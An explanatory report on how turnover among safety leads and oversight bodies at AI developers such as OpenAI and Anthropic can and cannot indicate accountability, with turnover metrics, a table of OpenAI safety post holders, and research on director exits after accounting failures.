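# Turnover of safety leads and board members at AI developers, and whether it shows accountability

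## Who answers for safety at an AI developer, and to whom

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, train large AI models and release them to the public. They also employ people to find out what could go wrong with a model and to argue for delay when the danger looks too great. A safety lead heads a team or function with that job. The oversight bodies are the board of directors, its committees and, at Anthropic, a trust. They can question management and in some matters overrule it. Safety leads and members of these bodies change often. Outsiders tend to treat this turnover, the replacement or loss of people in a set of posts over a stated period, as a sign of how seriously a company takes safety.

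Turnover is hard to interpret as a sign of accountability because the same departure can have several explanations. When a head of safety leaves, the company may have punished her for a failure. She may also have resigned in protest, taken a bigger job elsewhere, or simply had enough after four years. Sometimes the person who leaves gives the reason. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future, more capable systems, left in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities until they "reached a breaking point". That explains why he left, but doesn't show whether OpenAI did anything differently afterwards.

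In other cases the parties dispute even the basic facts. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Judging such a change requires knowing who decides at a developer and who can make that person explain the decision.

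### Who decides whether to train or release a model

Responsibility for safety usually follows roughly this chain. Safety teams test the model and write up what they find. An internal review group of senior staff from several departments uses the results to recommend a course of action. The chief executive makes the decision or delegates it. A board committee oversees the process, and the full board can overrule or replace the chief executive. Stockholders elect the board in an ordinary company, but at some AI developers a nonprofit or a trust does. Many people in this chain give advice, but far fewer hold a decision right, meaning the recognised power to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release.

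OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its models' most dangerous capabilities, follows this pattern closely. Staff test every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and some systems only its employees will use. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results, judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, so it cannot block a decision by delaying it. He appoints its chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions and require reports from him, and the board can reverse them. If a model reaches the highest threshold, called Critical, OpenAI must halt development until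 it has specified adequate safeguards.

These rules are changing. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI added that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves open whether all of them are.

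Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. After approving the report, they send it, with their decision and the internal criticism, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report only if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create.

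If the chair of OpenAI's advisory group leaves, the chief executive loses an adviser, whereas Anthropic loses one of the two people whose approval it requires if its Responsible Scaling Officer leaves. How much that approval restrains Anthropic's chief executive depends on who has the power to replace the officer, and Anthropic does not say who does in the policy's governance section.

### Public benefit corporations, and two kinds of control

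Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), a Greek news report, gives OpenAI's full name as OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation can earn profits for its stockholders, but its charter names a public benefit. Under the law of Delaware, the US state where both companies are incorporated, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

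A board can therefore hold back a profitable model for the public's sake and cite the charter if investors object. The legal form does much less to make a board do so. Only stockholders can sue over how the board balances investors' interests against the public's, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A person harmed by a model cannot bring this kind of suit. The legal form also doesn't determine who chooses the directors.

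Formal control is the legal power to appoint and remove directors or executives. Effective control is the practical ability to get one's way, with or without that legal power. A board with formal control may still be unwilling to dismiss a chief executive because investors back him, because much of the staff might follow him out, or because most of what the directors know about the models comes from him. OpenAI's safety committee depends, at least in part, on the people it oversees for information about their work. When OpenAI turned the committee into an independent board committee in September 2024, the company arranged for its leadership to brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases.

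An oversight body can also gain power without any change in membership, which a count of arrivals and departures would miss. For example, on 29 April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). This gives the trustees access to information that management did not write.

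### What accountability means

When a safety lead or director leaves, somebody usually says that the company has held someone accountable. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the word a narrow meaning that can be checked against the facts. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition applies fairly easily to companies. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a superior, a court or a committee. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

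When a release goes wrong, the chief executive is the actor and the board committee is the forum. He has to tell the directors why he went ahead, and they can ask what the tests found and who objected. If they conclude that he acted badly, the board may cut his bonus, forbid him to release the next model without its consent, or dismiss him.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability must include consequences, and some think that reporting, questioning and judging are enough. Bovens includes consequences but requires only that sanctions be possible, so a forum that hears a convincing explanation and imposes nothing has still held the actor to account. Accountability therefore does not require a dismissal, nor does a dismissal establish it, because a company can dismiss someone without anyone having asked or answered a question.

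A safety lead normally answers to the chief executive, who answers to the board. When the chief executive dismisses the safety lead, he may well be holding her to account, but the dismissal does not show whether anyone has held him to account. It may also remove the person best placed to tell the board what he did.

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability:

- Responsibility is a person's duty to do something, or their share in having caused an outcome. An engineer who switches off a monitoring system bears responsibility for what follows, even if nobody ever asks her about it.
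- Transparency is openness about what one does. A developer that publishes its test results on the day of a release is being transparent, but no particular body need be in a position to demand an explanation of them. Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability and no more than that.
- Control is power over what others do. A chief executive who orders a team to stop a training run controls the run, and nobody has had to justify anything. Bovens counts accountability as one form of control among several.

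Bovens's later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality that people ascribe to an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. A company that calls itself accountable is usually claiming the virtue, while changes of personnel are relevant to the mechanism.

Another difficulty is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that an outsider can hardly tell who should answer for it. Turnover makes this worse because people often leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly, and the organisation is left with what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each person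 in proportion to what they did. Bovens finds the last the most morally adequate. It also takes the most work, because someone has to establish who did what.

A company under pressure can take the easier option of scapegoating, which means removing someone who did not cause a failure in order to appear to have dealt with it. Bovens observes that giving account in public after a disaster can bring a kind of catharsis, and that the people who give it may be the "real or reputed perpetrators". If a company mainly wants the episode to be over, removing someone who is only reputed to be responsible may serve that purpose equally well.

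### Five questions about a change of personnel

Five questions help to tell a substantive change from a nominal one:

1. After the change, does a named person or body hold a decision right?
2. Who can appoint and remove them?
3. Did the people who made the change give their reasons to someone able to question them?
4. Did whoever made the contested decision bear a consequence?
5. Did later decisions change?

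Outsiders need to know what the person responsible for safety has the right to decide, because a company can appoint a "chief safety officer" and give the officer nothing to decide. They also need a name, because they cannot follow what happens to people they cannot identify. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted in April 2025, for instance, that OpenAI's new framework did not identify the members of the Safety Advisory Group. Finally, they need to know who can appoint and remove the responsible person, because that affects how freely the person can use the right to decide. A safety lead who can veto a release, but whom the chief executive can dismiss immediately, has formal authority and perhaps little else.

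The questions about reasons and consequences come from Bovens's definition. Testimony to a board committee counts as giving reasons to a forum, but a blog post addressed to the world does not, however candid it is. The consequence has to fall on whoever made the decision, but it need not be dismissal, since losing the power to make the next decision alone also counts.

Later decisions matter because one purpose of accountability, according to Bovens, is learning, since people who expect to answer for their mistakes have a reason to look for better ways of working. The effect on later decisions is probably the hardest of the five to settle, because each new model differs from the last, the tests change, and a company may become more careful out of fear of a lawsuit, without any influence from its board.

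Published policies and charters often show who has the authority to make a decision and who appoints them, but the board's questions and the chief executive's answers usually stay in private minutes unless a court, a legislature or a former employee makes them public.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a developer's head of safety writes to the chief executive in March that the monitoring on a new model is too weak to catch misuse. The chief executive releases the model in April, and in June criminals use it to shut down a hospital network. In July he dismisses her, and the company announces that it has strengthened its safety leadership. Her successor has the same title, gives similar advice and reports to the same chief executive. Nobody on the board has asked to see the March letter, and the next model is released on schedule with the same monitoring.

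The answers to all five questions show that this replacement was scapegoating. The successor has no decision-making authority, and the chief executive can remove him at will. The announcement went to nobody who could demand a reply. The man who chose to release the model lost nothing by it and made his next decision the same way.

In a second version, the head of safety is still dismissed, but the board committee reads the letter, questions both her and the chief executive, and concludes that he was wrong to go ahead. The board withholds his bonus and rules that the new head of safety must sign off every release and that only the committee can remove him. In October the new head of safety holds a model back for six weeks. The board has still done his predecessor an injustice if it lets her dismissal stand, and the company has lost someone whose judgement proved sound. But oversight is stronger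 than it was in March. Both versions contain one departure in one year, so they would score the same on any measure of turnover.

In the other case, nobody leaves. A head of safety holds her post for ten years and never uses her right to stop any release. Perhaps she is very effective because teams know what she would refuse and fix the problems before a model reaches her. Bovens describes this effect, in which people who expect a bad verdict adjust their conduct in advance. Or perhaps the chief executive, who can replace her, has kept her because she never refuses anything. The company may also have built nothing dangerous enough to stop.

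Her length of service and the absence of vetoes are consistent with all of these. A record of what happened before the formal decisions would help. It should show whether teams postponed releases after talking to her, whether she attached conditions to her approvals and anyone checked that the teams met them, and whether she ever lost an argument with the chief executive and took it to the board. If ten years of files contain no objections, even though her own staff reported serious problems, her right to stop a release is mostly a formality.

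Fixed terms also make turnover harder to interpret. If OpenAI's chief executive replaced the whole Safety Advisory Group when its one-year terms ran out, he might be bringing in fresh perspectives, which is a stated aim of the framework, or removing people who had advised against a release. If he reappointed everyone, an outsider could not tell whether he valued their independence or their compliance. Comparing the group's past recommendations with what he did about them would help show his reasons. OpenAI commits in the framework to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and to give employees who ask a summary of its recommendations on capability levels.

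## How turnover is measured

Any measure of turnover depends on what counts as leaving. Obsolete reported that in July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the first head of its Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning. A count of people leaving the company would miss this move, while a count of changes in who holds each senior safety post would include it. The second count is usually more useful for questions about oversight, because someone who moves to another job can no longer object to a release with the authority of the old one.

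### Headcount, departures and empty seats

Imagine a safety team with 20 people on 1 January. During the year eight leave the company, two move to product teams and six join, so the team ends the year with 16. Its net change in headcount is:

new hires + transfers in − people leaving the company − transfers out = 6 + 0 − 8 − 2 = −4

The separation rate shows how many people left relative to the size of the team:

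separation rate = departures in the period ÷ average number of people in the group = 10 ÷ 18 = 56%

The average is the midpoint of 20 and 16. Counting only the eight who left the company would lower the rate to 44%. For periods other than a year, dividing the rate by the period's length in years gives an annual rate.

The two measures can give conflicting results. If the developer had hired ten people instead of six, headcount would not have changed, even though the number of people who left, taking their knowledge with them, equaled half the original team.

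Tenure is the time one person holds one seat. The median, the middle value once the tenures are in order, is usually more informative than the average, because one founder who stays for 15 years can pull the average far above what most people experience. It also helps to know how long a seat had no holder:

vacancy share = time without a holder ÷ time the seat existed

Nobody can resign from an empty seat, so a developer that leaves one unfilled for years will have very low turnover in it.

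### People who are still in post

Median tenure is harder to calculate when some people haven't left yet. Suppose a developer has appointed five safety leads. Two left after 6 and 12 months, and three are still in the job after 3, 9 and 20 months. If an analyst drops the three who remain, the median tenure is 9 months and nobody appears to have stayed more than a year, although one has already served 20 months. Treating the three as if they had left today also makes tenures look too short, because each will serve longer than they have so far.

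Survival analysis deals with this problem. Medical statisticians use it for trials that end while some patients are still alive. It treats the tenure of someone still in post as an unfinished spell (a "censored" one, in the technical vocabulary), which shows that the person lasted at least a certain time and nothing about what comes after. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the probability S(t) of remaining in post beyond time t:

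S(t) = the product of (1 − d/n) over every time up to t at which someone left

Here d is the number of people who left at that time and n is the number whose spells had lasted at least that long. In the example, four people reached six months and one of them left, so the probability of lasting longer is 3/4. Two people reached twelve months and one left, which halves that probability. The estimated probability of lasting more than a year is therefore 3/8, or about 38%. The median tenure is 12 months, when the probability first falls to half or below.

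The method assumes that people with unfinished spells are just as likely to leave as others who have served equally long. A reorganisation that puts everyone's job in doubt would break that assumption.

An analyst can also count different kinds of exit separately. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, but the researchers believe it dismissed them for safety advocacy. Whichever account is right, a simple count of exits would group them with people who resigned for a better job.

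### Why five or ten seats show so little

If two of a developer's five safety leads leave in a year, the departure rate is 40%. That rate describes the year exactly, but it is much weaker evidence of a lasting tendency to lose safety leads, because one departure because of illness or a job offer changes it by 20 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. For two departures out of five, the standard exact method gives 5% to 85%. Four out of ten gives 12% to 74%, and it takes about 40 out of 100 to narrow the range to 30% to 50%.

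Small numbers also make comparisons between developers unreliable. If one developer loses two of its ten safety leads in a year and another loses five of ten, the difference could be due to chance. If the seven departures fell at random among the 20 seats, the two developers' losses would differ by at least three about 35% of the time.

These calculations also treat departures as independent. One reorganisation can end several tenures on the same day, and a departing leader may take colleagues along. Ten seats then provide less information than ten independent cases would, so the uncertainty is even greater than calculated.

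### Two OpenAI seats since 2023

Two of the most closely watched safety jobs at OpenAI, the head of Preparedness and the head of safety systems, aren't independent of each other. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported from OpenAI's job listing that the head of Preparedness works inside the Safety Systems organisation, which the head of safety systems runs.

The following table gives their holders, with tenures rounded to whole months and the position as of 7 October 2026.

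| Seat | Holder | Start | End | Time in seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | December 2023 or earlier | July 2024 | about 7 months |
| Head of Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 | late March 2025 | about 8 months |
| Head of Preparedness | nobody | late March 2025 | 3 February 2026 | about 10 months |
| Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | 3 February 2026 (announcement) | unclear | 8 months if still in post |
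| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | unclear | 2024, probably November | unknown |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024, probably November | July 2026 | about 20 months |
| Head of safety systems | Saachi Jain | July 2026, as interim head | none known | 3 months if still in post |

Obsolete dates OpenAI's Preparedness team to December 2023, while Mint's *'Things to move fast'* says only that OpenAI announced it in 2023 with Mądry in charge. Quiñonero Candela took over from him in July 2024, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations. In mid-April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier, so he too had left the post but stayed at the company.

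OpenAI told Obsolete at the time that it had spread the preparedness work across several teams. It advertised for a new head of Preparedness in December 2025 and announced on 3 February 2026 that Scandinaro, from Anthropic, would take the job (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). His position since the summer is unclear because of the dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the team. In the statement Constantin quoted on 18 August, OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, but did not mention a head of Preparedness.

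For safety systems, Heidecke's tenure is hard to measure because sources imply different dates for when he took over from Weng. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, says he took over when she left to co-found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Obsolete dates her departure to November 2024, which would give him about 20 months in the role. But The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) says he held the role for two years, so he may have taken over before she left the company. Wired reported his exit on 10 July 2026, and aidatumpoint's blog post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* gives his leaving date as the end of July.

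Jain began as interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. By 18 August a spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety". OpenAI may have made her permanent head, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title.

The three completed tenures with known dates lasted 7, 8 and 20 months, so their median is eight months. When unfinished tenures are included, the median depends on whether Scandinaro is still in post. If he is, the Kaplan–Meier estimate falls to exactly one half at eight months and stays there until month 20, so the median could be anywhere from 8 to 20 months. If he lost the seat when the team's work was allegedly split up at the end of July, the median is seven or eight months.

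The vacancy share depends even more on how the seat is defined. If the Preparedness seat existed continuously from December 2023 to the end of July 2026, it was vacant for ten of about 32 months, or roughly a third of the time. One could argue instead that OpenAI abolished the seat in March 2025, when it distributed the work, and created a new one when it advertised that December. On that view, the seat was vacant only for the five weeks or so between the listing and Scandinaro's appointment, or about 5% of the time it existed. The ten-month figure is more useful for judging oversight, because no single person had the job of leading this work during that time. The five-week figure is a better guide to how fast OpenAI hires once it has decided to.

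If somebody led safety systems throughout and Scandinaro and Jain are both still in post, the holders of the two seats served about 58 months combined between December 2023 and 7 October 2026, and four of them left their seats. That is about 0.8 departures per person per year. Four departures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Assuming a constant risk of leaving, the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.1, so expected tenure could be anywhere from under six months to over four years.

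### Kokotajlo's estimate

Counting a larger group of staff would reduce this uncertainty. The closest thing to such a count for OpenAI is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left the company in April 2024. That August, he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left, as Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI uses the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence, for autonomous systems that could do most economically valuable work. AGI safety is research on preventing such systems from causing a catastrophe.

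His estimate has two possible meanings. If he was following the same 30 people, 14 of them, or 47%, had gone. New hires would not change that percentage, but we would need to count them to know how many people worked on AGI safety in August 2024. If he was instead comparing the size of the group at two dates, the net change was −14, and the number of people who left could be larger or smaller.

The separation rate would be 14 ÷ 23, or 61%, if OpenAI had hired nobody into the group and moved nobody in or out of it. If it had hired five people in the meantime and transferred nobody, 19 must have left, and the rate would be 83%. If it had hired nobody and four of the 14 had moved to other OpenAI teams, only ten would have left the company, and the rate would be 43%. Kokotajlo said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, but it isn't clear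 whether he included them in the 16.

His figures are also approximate. "About 30" to "about 16" could describe a fall from 28 to 18, which is 36%, or from 32 to 14, which is 56%. He had left four months earlier, so he no longer saw the team from the inside. He described a steady exodus during 2024 but gave no exact starting date, so the loss can't be converted into a reliable annual rate.

The estimate still deserves some weight. Goldman named ten other researchers who had left, including John Schulman, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. If Kokotajlo counted all of them among his 30, known departures account for most of the gap. OpenAI defended its safety record in a comment the magazine added the next day, but did not give a different figure.

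Nobody seems to have published a later count on the same basis as Kokotajlo's. Reports since then have mostly covered individual departures and the closure of teams. For example, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026 and transferred all seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That reduced the team's headcount to zero without anyone having to leave the company. Researchers cannot use these reports to update Kokotajlo's figure, because journalists hear about senior people leaving far more often than about junior people joining.

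### How press counts and titles mislead

In July 2026 Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI always seems to be leaving, and offered a timeline as support. The timeline lists Leike, Miles Brundage, Andrea Vallone, Joshua Achiam and Heidecke, who each led a different area of work, from the control of future systems to the mental health of users. It omits Mądry, Quiñonero Candela and Weng, and includes only one of the four departures from the two seats above.

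Gizmodo described safety leadership as "loosely defined" and admitted that its timeline might have gaps. The timeline is reasonable evidence that many people with safety responsibilities have left OpenAI, but it is nearly useless as a record of how often one job changes hands, because a different definition could have made it longer or shorter. The aidatumpoint post on Heidecke's exit acknowledges this problem, calling him the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years, "depending on how you count".

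Reports also get successions wrong. The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness to Strengthen AI Safety* says Scandinaro replaced Mądry, which leaves out Quiñonero Candela and the ten months after him. Most reports in July 2026 said Jain was succeeding Heidecke for the time being, but Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, wrote that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role. That executive was Mia Glaese, to whom Jain reported. Counting Glaese as the successor would mean that OpenAI had abolished the seat and given its duties to someone more senior, while counting Jain would mean that the seat survived and its holder had a new boss.

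Vague job titles can also lead readers to confuse two people. On 9 July 2026, Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported that a top safety and policy executive would leave on 24 July. This was almost certainly Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist and former head of mission alignment. He had announced on 8 July that he would leave on the 24th, according to 莊, in *OpenAI再失一名元老*, a Chinese-language report. He had also worked with OpenAI's head of global affairs on regulation, which fits the word "policy". But a reader who saw the news about Heidecke a day after Chang's report could easily have thought he was the executive it described.

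David Robinson's departure in the autumn caused similar confusion. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* called him the head of OpenAI's safety department. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* gave his title as Safety Transparency Lead, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, said he had led transparency work on the safety team. The narrower title is more credible because it is more specific and OpenAI had named Jain head of safety only weeks before. Robinson's criticism of the company's safety culture may be just as important either way, but his departure did not leave the head of safety position vacant.

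Heidecke was the only head of safety that OpenAI lost between July and early October 2026, although headlines suggested that it had lost three, including Achiam and Robinson.

Leave causes a different kind of error, because it may or may not lead to an exit. In August 2024 Fortune (2024) included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in an article on executive departures, although he had described his absence as a sabbatical until the end of the year. Two years later he was running much of the company's product business. In April 2026 Fidji Simo, then one of OpenAI's most senior executives, started what Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) described as several weeks of medical leave. She gave up her full-time role in July.

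### Safety exits beside commercial ones

A high rate of departures among safety leads might reflect either a problem with safety or high turnover in every department of a fast-changing company. Comparing their departure rate with that of other executives over the same months helps distinguish these explanations.

OpenAI lost many senior people outside safety in 2026. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) listed seven who had left or stepped back by mid-August. Three left in April: Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science; Bill Peebles, who led the video product Sora; and Srinivas Narayanan, who oversaw technology for business applications. The others were Simo, head of marketing Kate Rouch, former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, who had been there for eight months. On the safety side, Heidecke, Achiam and Sandhini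 Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group, left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, followed after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*.

That makes seven exits outside safety and four within it, but these counts cannot show which group had the higher rate. If OpenAI had 16 senior safety posts and 28 others, both groups would have lost a quarter of their members. If it had six senior safety posts and 30 others, safety would have lost two-thirds and the rest less than a quarter. The actual numbers of posts are unknown, and reporters may also have been more alert to exits from safety than from areas such as finance.

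The reasons also differ within each group. Simo and Rouch both stepped back because of their health. One of Axios's sources called the wider departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders, and the article linked the changes to OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing. These other explanations make it harder to treat that summer's safety exits as purely safety-related, though safety leads may still have had their own reasons for leaving then.

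Vacancies allow a slightly better comparison. OpenAI's head of communications left in January 2026, and her successor, Jill Hazelbaker, will not start until early December, so the job will have been without a permanent holder for about 11 months, according to UA.News' *Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to join OpenAI*. The gap at Preparedness was about as long, so a gap of ten months is not, on its own, a sign that OpenAI cares less about safety than about its other work. But OpenAI handled the two gaps differently. It offered Hazelbaker the communications job as early as the spring, hired a recruiting firm in the summer and had another executive, Chris Lehane, lead the team in the meantime. At Preparedness, it spread the work across several teams and advertised publicly for a new head only after about nine months, though it may have searched privately before then.

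Retention data would provide a better baseline than lists of names. A retention rate is the share of people a company hired in a given period who still work there after, for example, two years. An analyst could estimate it for each AI developer from public career profiles, and might find that one developer keeps its staff longer than another. But the estimate would cover the whole workforce and would not reliably identify who works on safety, so it could not show whether safety staff leave sooner than their colleagues. Profiles also lag behind events, as Quiñonero Candela's three-week delay illustrates.

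### What developers do not publish

To calculate these measures properly, outsiders would need regular counts of safety staff and the number who joined, transferred or left between counts. They would also need the start and end dates of everyone who has held a senior safety seat, including interim holders, and a breakdown of exits into resignations, dismissals and reassignments. No AI developer appears to publish such a record. Even basic facts about reporting lines can be missing. Constantin noted that OpenAI had not publicly named the executive responsible for the Preparedness work until it disputed the report of the team's closure in August 2026.

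Publishing turnover figures for a small team could expose individuals, particularly anyone the developer had dismissed. For junior staff, developers could largely avoid this by publishing yearly totals for the whole safety workforce. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold the start and end dates of heads of safety, since their names usually become public anyway.

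## What research on other companies says about turnover after failure

Outside AI, researchers have thousands of departures to study instead of a handful. Most of their work covers the chief executives and outside directors of listed American companies, because public records show who holds those posts. (An outside director has no relationship with the company apart from the board seat.) Their findings bear on three hypotheses about why people leave around the time of a failure:

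| Hypothesis | Who leaves | When | What happens to the company's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Those who caused the failure or should have caught it, especially when it was serious | After the failure becomes known | It improves |
| Scapegoating | Someone less powerful than the person who made the decision | After the failure becomes known | It stays much the same |
| Early exit | Insiders who see trouble coming, whether or not they caused it | Before the failure becomes known | Nothing changes until the problem comes out |

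All three can happen at one company. For example, a director who has seen the accounts might resign in January, the chief executive might dismiss the finance chief in June when the error becomes public, and the board might replace the chief executive in December.

### Directors after an accounting failure

When a company restates its earnings, it admits that accounts it has already published broke the accounting rules. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, used restatements to test whether directors face consequences for poor oversight. He followed 409 companies that announced restatements between 1997 and 2001. Of these, 264 had overstated their profits and 69 had understated them. The other 76 restated for technical reasons, such as a new accounting rule, and had done nothing wrong. If directors are disciplined for poor oversight, they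 should leave most often at companies that overstated profits and hardly more than usual at those that restated for technical reasons.

Within three years of a restatement being announced, 48% of outside directors had left the companies that had overstated profits, compared with 28% at companies that had understated them and 19% at companies whose restatements were technical. In the three years before the announcements, between 13% and 16% had left in each group.

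Companies that overstate their profits also tend to be doing badly, and directors leave struggling companies anyway. Srinivasan therefore paired each of the 264 companies with one in a similar line of business that had performed about as poorly but had not restated. The paired companies lost 33% of their outside directors. The 264 companies lost about 610 of their 1,272 outside directors. At the paired companies' rate, they would have lost about 420. So roughly two-thirds of the departures would probably have happened without the accounting failures.

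The discipline hypothesis also predicts that the directors most responsible, here the members of the audit committee that oversees the accounts, will leave most often. On average, they were no more likely to leave than other outside directors, and they were more likely to leave only when the misstatement was severe. Each additional five quarters of misstated accounts raised the chance of leaving by about five percentage points for other outside directors and about ten for audit committee members. A change of chief executive raised the chance of leaving by 20 points or more, the largest effect Srinivasan found.

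Directors of the companies that had overstated profits also lost seats elsewhere. The average number of other listed boards they sat on fell from 1.28 to 0.97, and audit committee members lost more seats than their colleagues. Investors sued only 78 of the 2,016 outside directors in the whole sample, and in every settlement with known terms the directors paid nothing themselves. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, cited none of the outside directors in its enforcement actions. Directors therefore suffered mainly through damage to their reputations. This is a consequence but not accountability in Bovens's sense, because a company can stop inviting someone onto its board without asking for an explanation.

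Srinivasan could not rule out that directors left by choice, to avoid the extra work or protect their reputations. He also had to drop 187 companies that had stopped filing the reports he needed because they had merged or left the stock exchange, and these may include some of the worst failures. A restatement also requires somebody to have found the error, and sometimes the audit committee may have found it by doing its job.

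There is much less evidence that conduct improves afterwards. Srinivasan measured who left, but did not test whether the accounts became more reliable. He cites work by Farber on 87 companies that had faced enforcement action by the regulator. Their audit committees had fewer financial experts than those of comparable companies. The gap remained four years after the fraud came to light, so replacing people had apparently not fixed an obvious weakness.

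Findings on executive turnover conflict. Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues (2006), in *A changing of the guard*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs were more than twice as likely to leave after a material restatement as those at matched companies. But among the earlier studies that Srinivasan reviews, Beneish found no unusual turnover of chief executives after companies were caught overstating income, and Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff found no link between fraud and later changes of managers or directors. The studies examined different samples and kinds of misconduct, which may partly explain the disagreement.

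### How researchers decide that someone was forced out

A study of discipline ideally separates people whom the company pushed out from people who chose to go. Researchers usually have to guess from public information. The most widely used method, which Parrino devised in 1997 for chief executives, has three steps, as Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, describe it:

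1. If the press reports that the chief executive was fired or ousted, or left because of pressure or policy differences, the departure counts as forced.
2. If the press reports nothing of the kind and the chief executive is under 60, it still counts as forced when the stated reason is something other than death, ill health or another job, or when a retirement comes with less than six months' notice.
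3. Researchers then look again at the cases from step 2. They change a case to voluntary if the press convincingly explains that the person left for reasons unrelated to the company's activities, or if the person stays on as chairman of the board.

The method depends on what companies choose to reveal. They do not have to give the real reason for a departure, and both the board and the executive usually prefer it to look voluntary. Jenter and Lewellen cite Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, who read private board minutes and found that boards had forced out some chief executives without any public sign of it.

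The age rule causes further errors because almost every departure after 60 counts as voluntary, although older chief executives also leave much more often when their companies do badly. This distorts comparisons between early and late years in the job. Jenter and Lewellen found that the yearly rate of "forced" departures was 78% lower from a chief executive's 17th year onwards than in the second year. When they measured turnover without sorting it into forced and voluntary, the decline was only 25%. Earlier researchers had taken the decline in forced departures as evidence that long-serving chief executives become hard to remove.

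The rules would produce some odd results if applied to AI safety leads. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI would count as forced because he left over policy differences. Most safety leads are well under 60, so one who left without naming a new job or a health problem would probably count as dismissed.

### Departures that a better year would have prevented

Jenter and Lewellen avoid the guesswork by asking a different question, namely how many chief executives left who would have stayed if the company had done well. They assume that departures at the best-performing companies have nothing to do with poor performance. Any higher rate at weaker companies must then come from the weakness:

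performance-induced rate = (departure rate at a given level of performance − departure rate among top performers) ÷ (1 − departure rate among top performers)

In the worst-performing tenth of companies, about 18.7% of chief executives left each year, compared with 7.7% in the best tenth. If the best tenth's rate reflects only departures unrelated to poor performance, then poor performance accounts for a departure rate of (0.187 − 0.077) ÷ (1 − 0.077), or about 12% a year, in the worst tenth. The division allows for chief executives who would have left that year both for poor performance and for other reasons.

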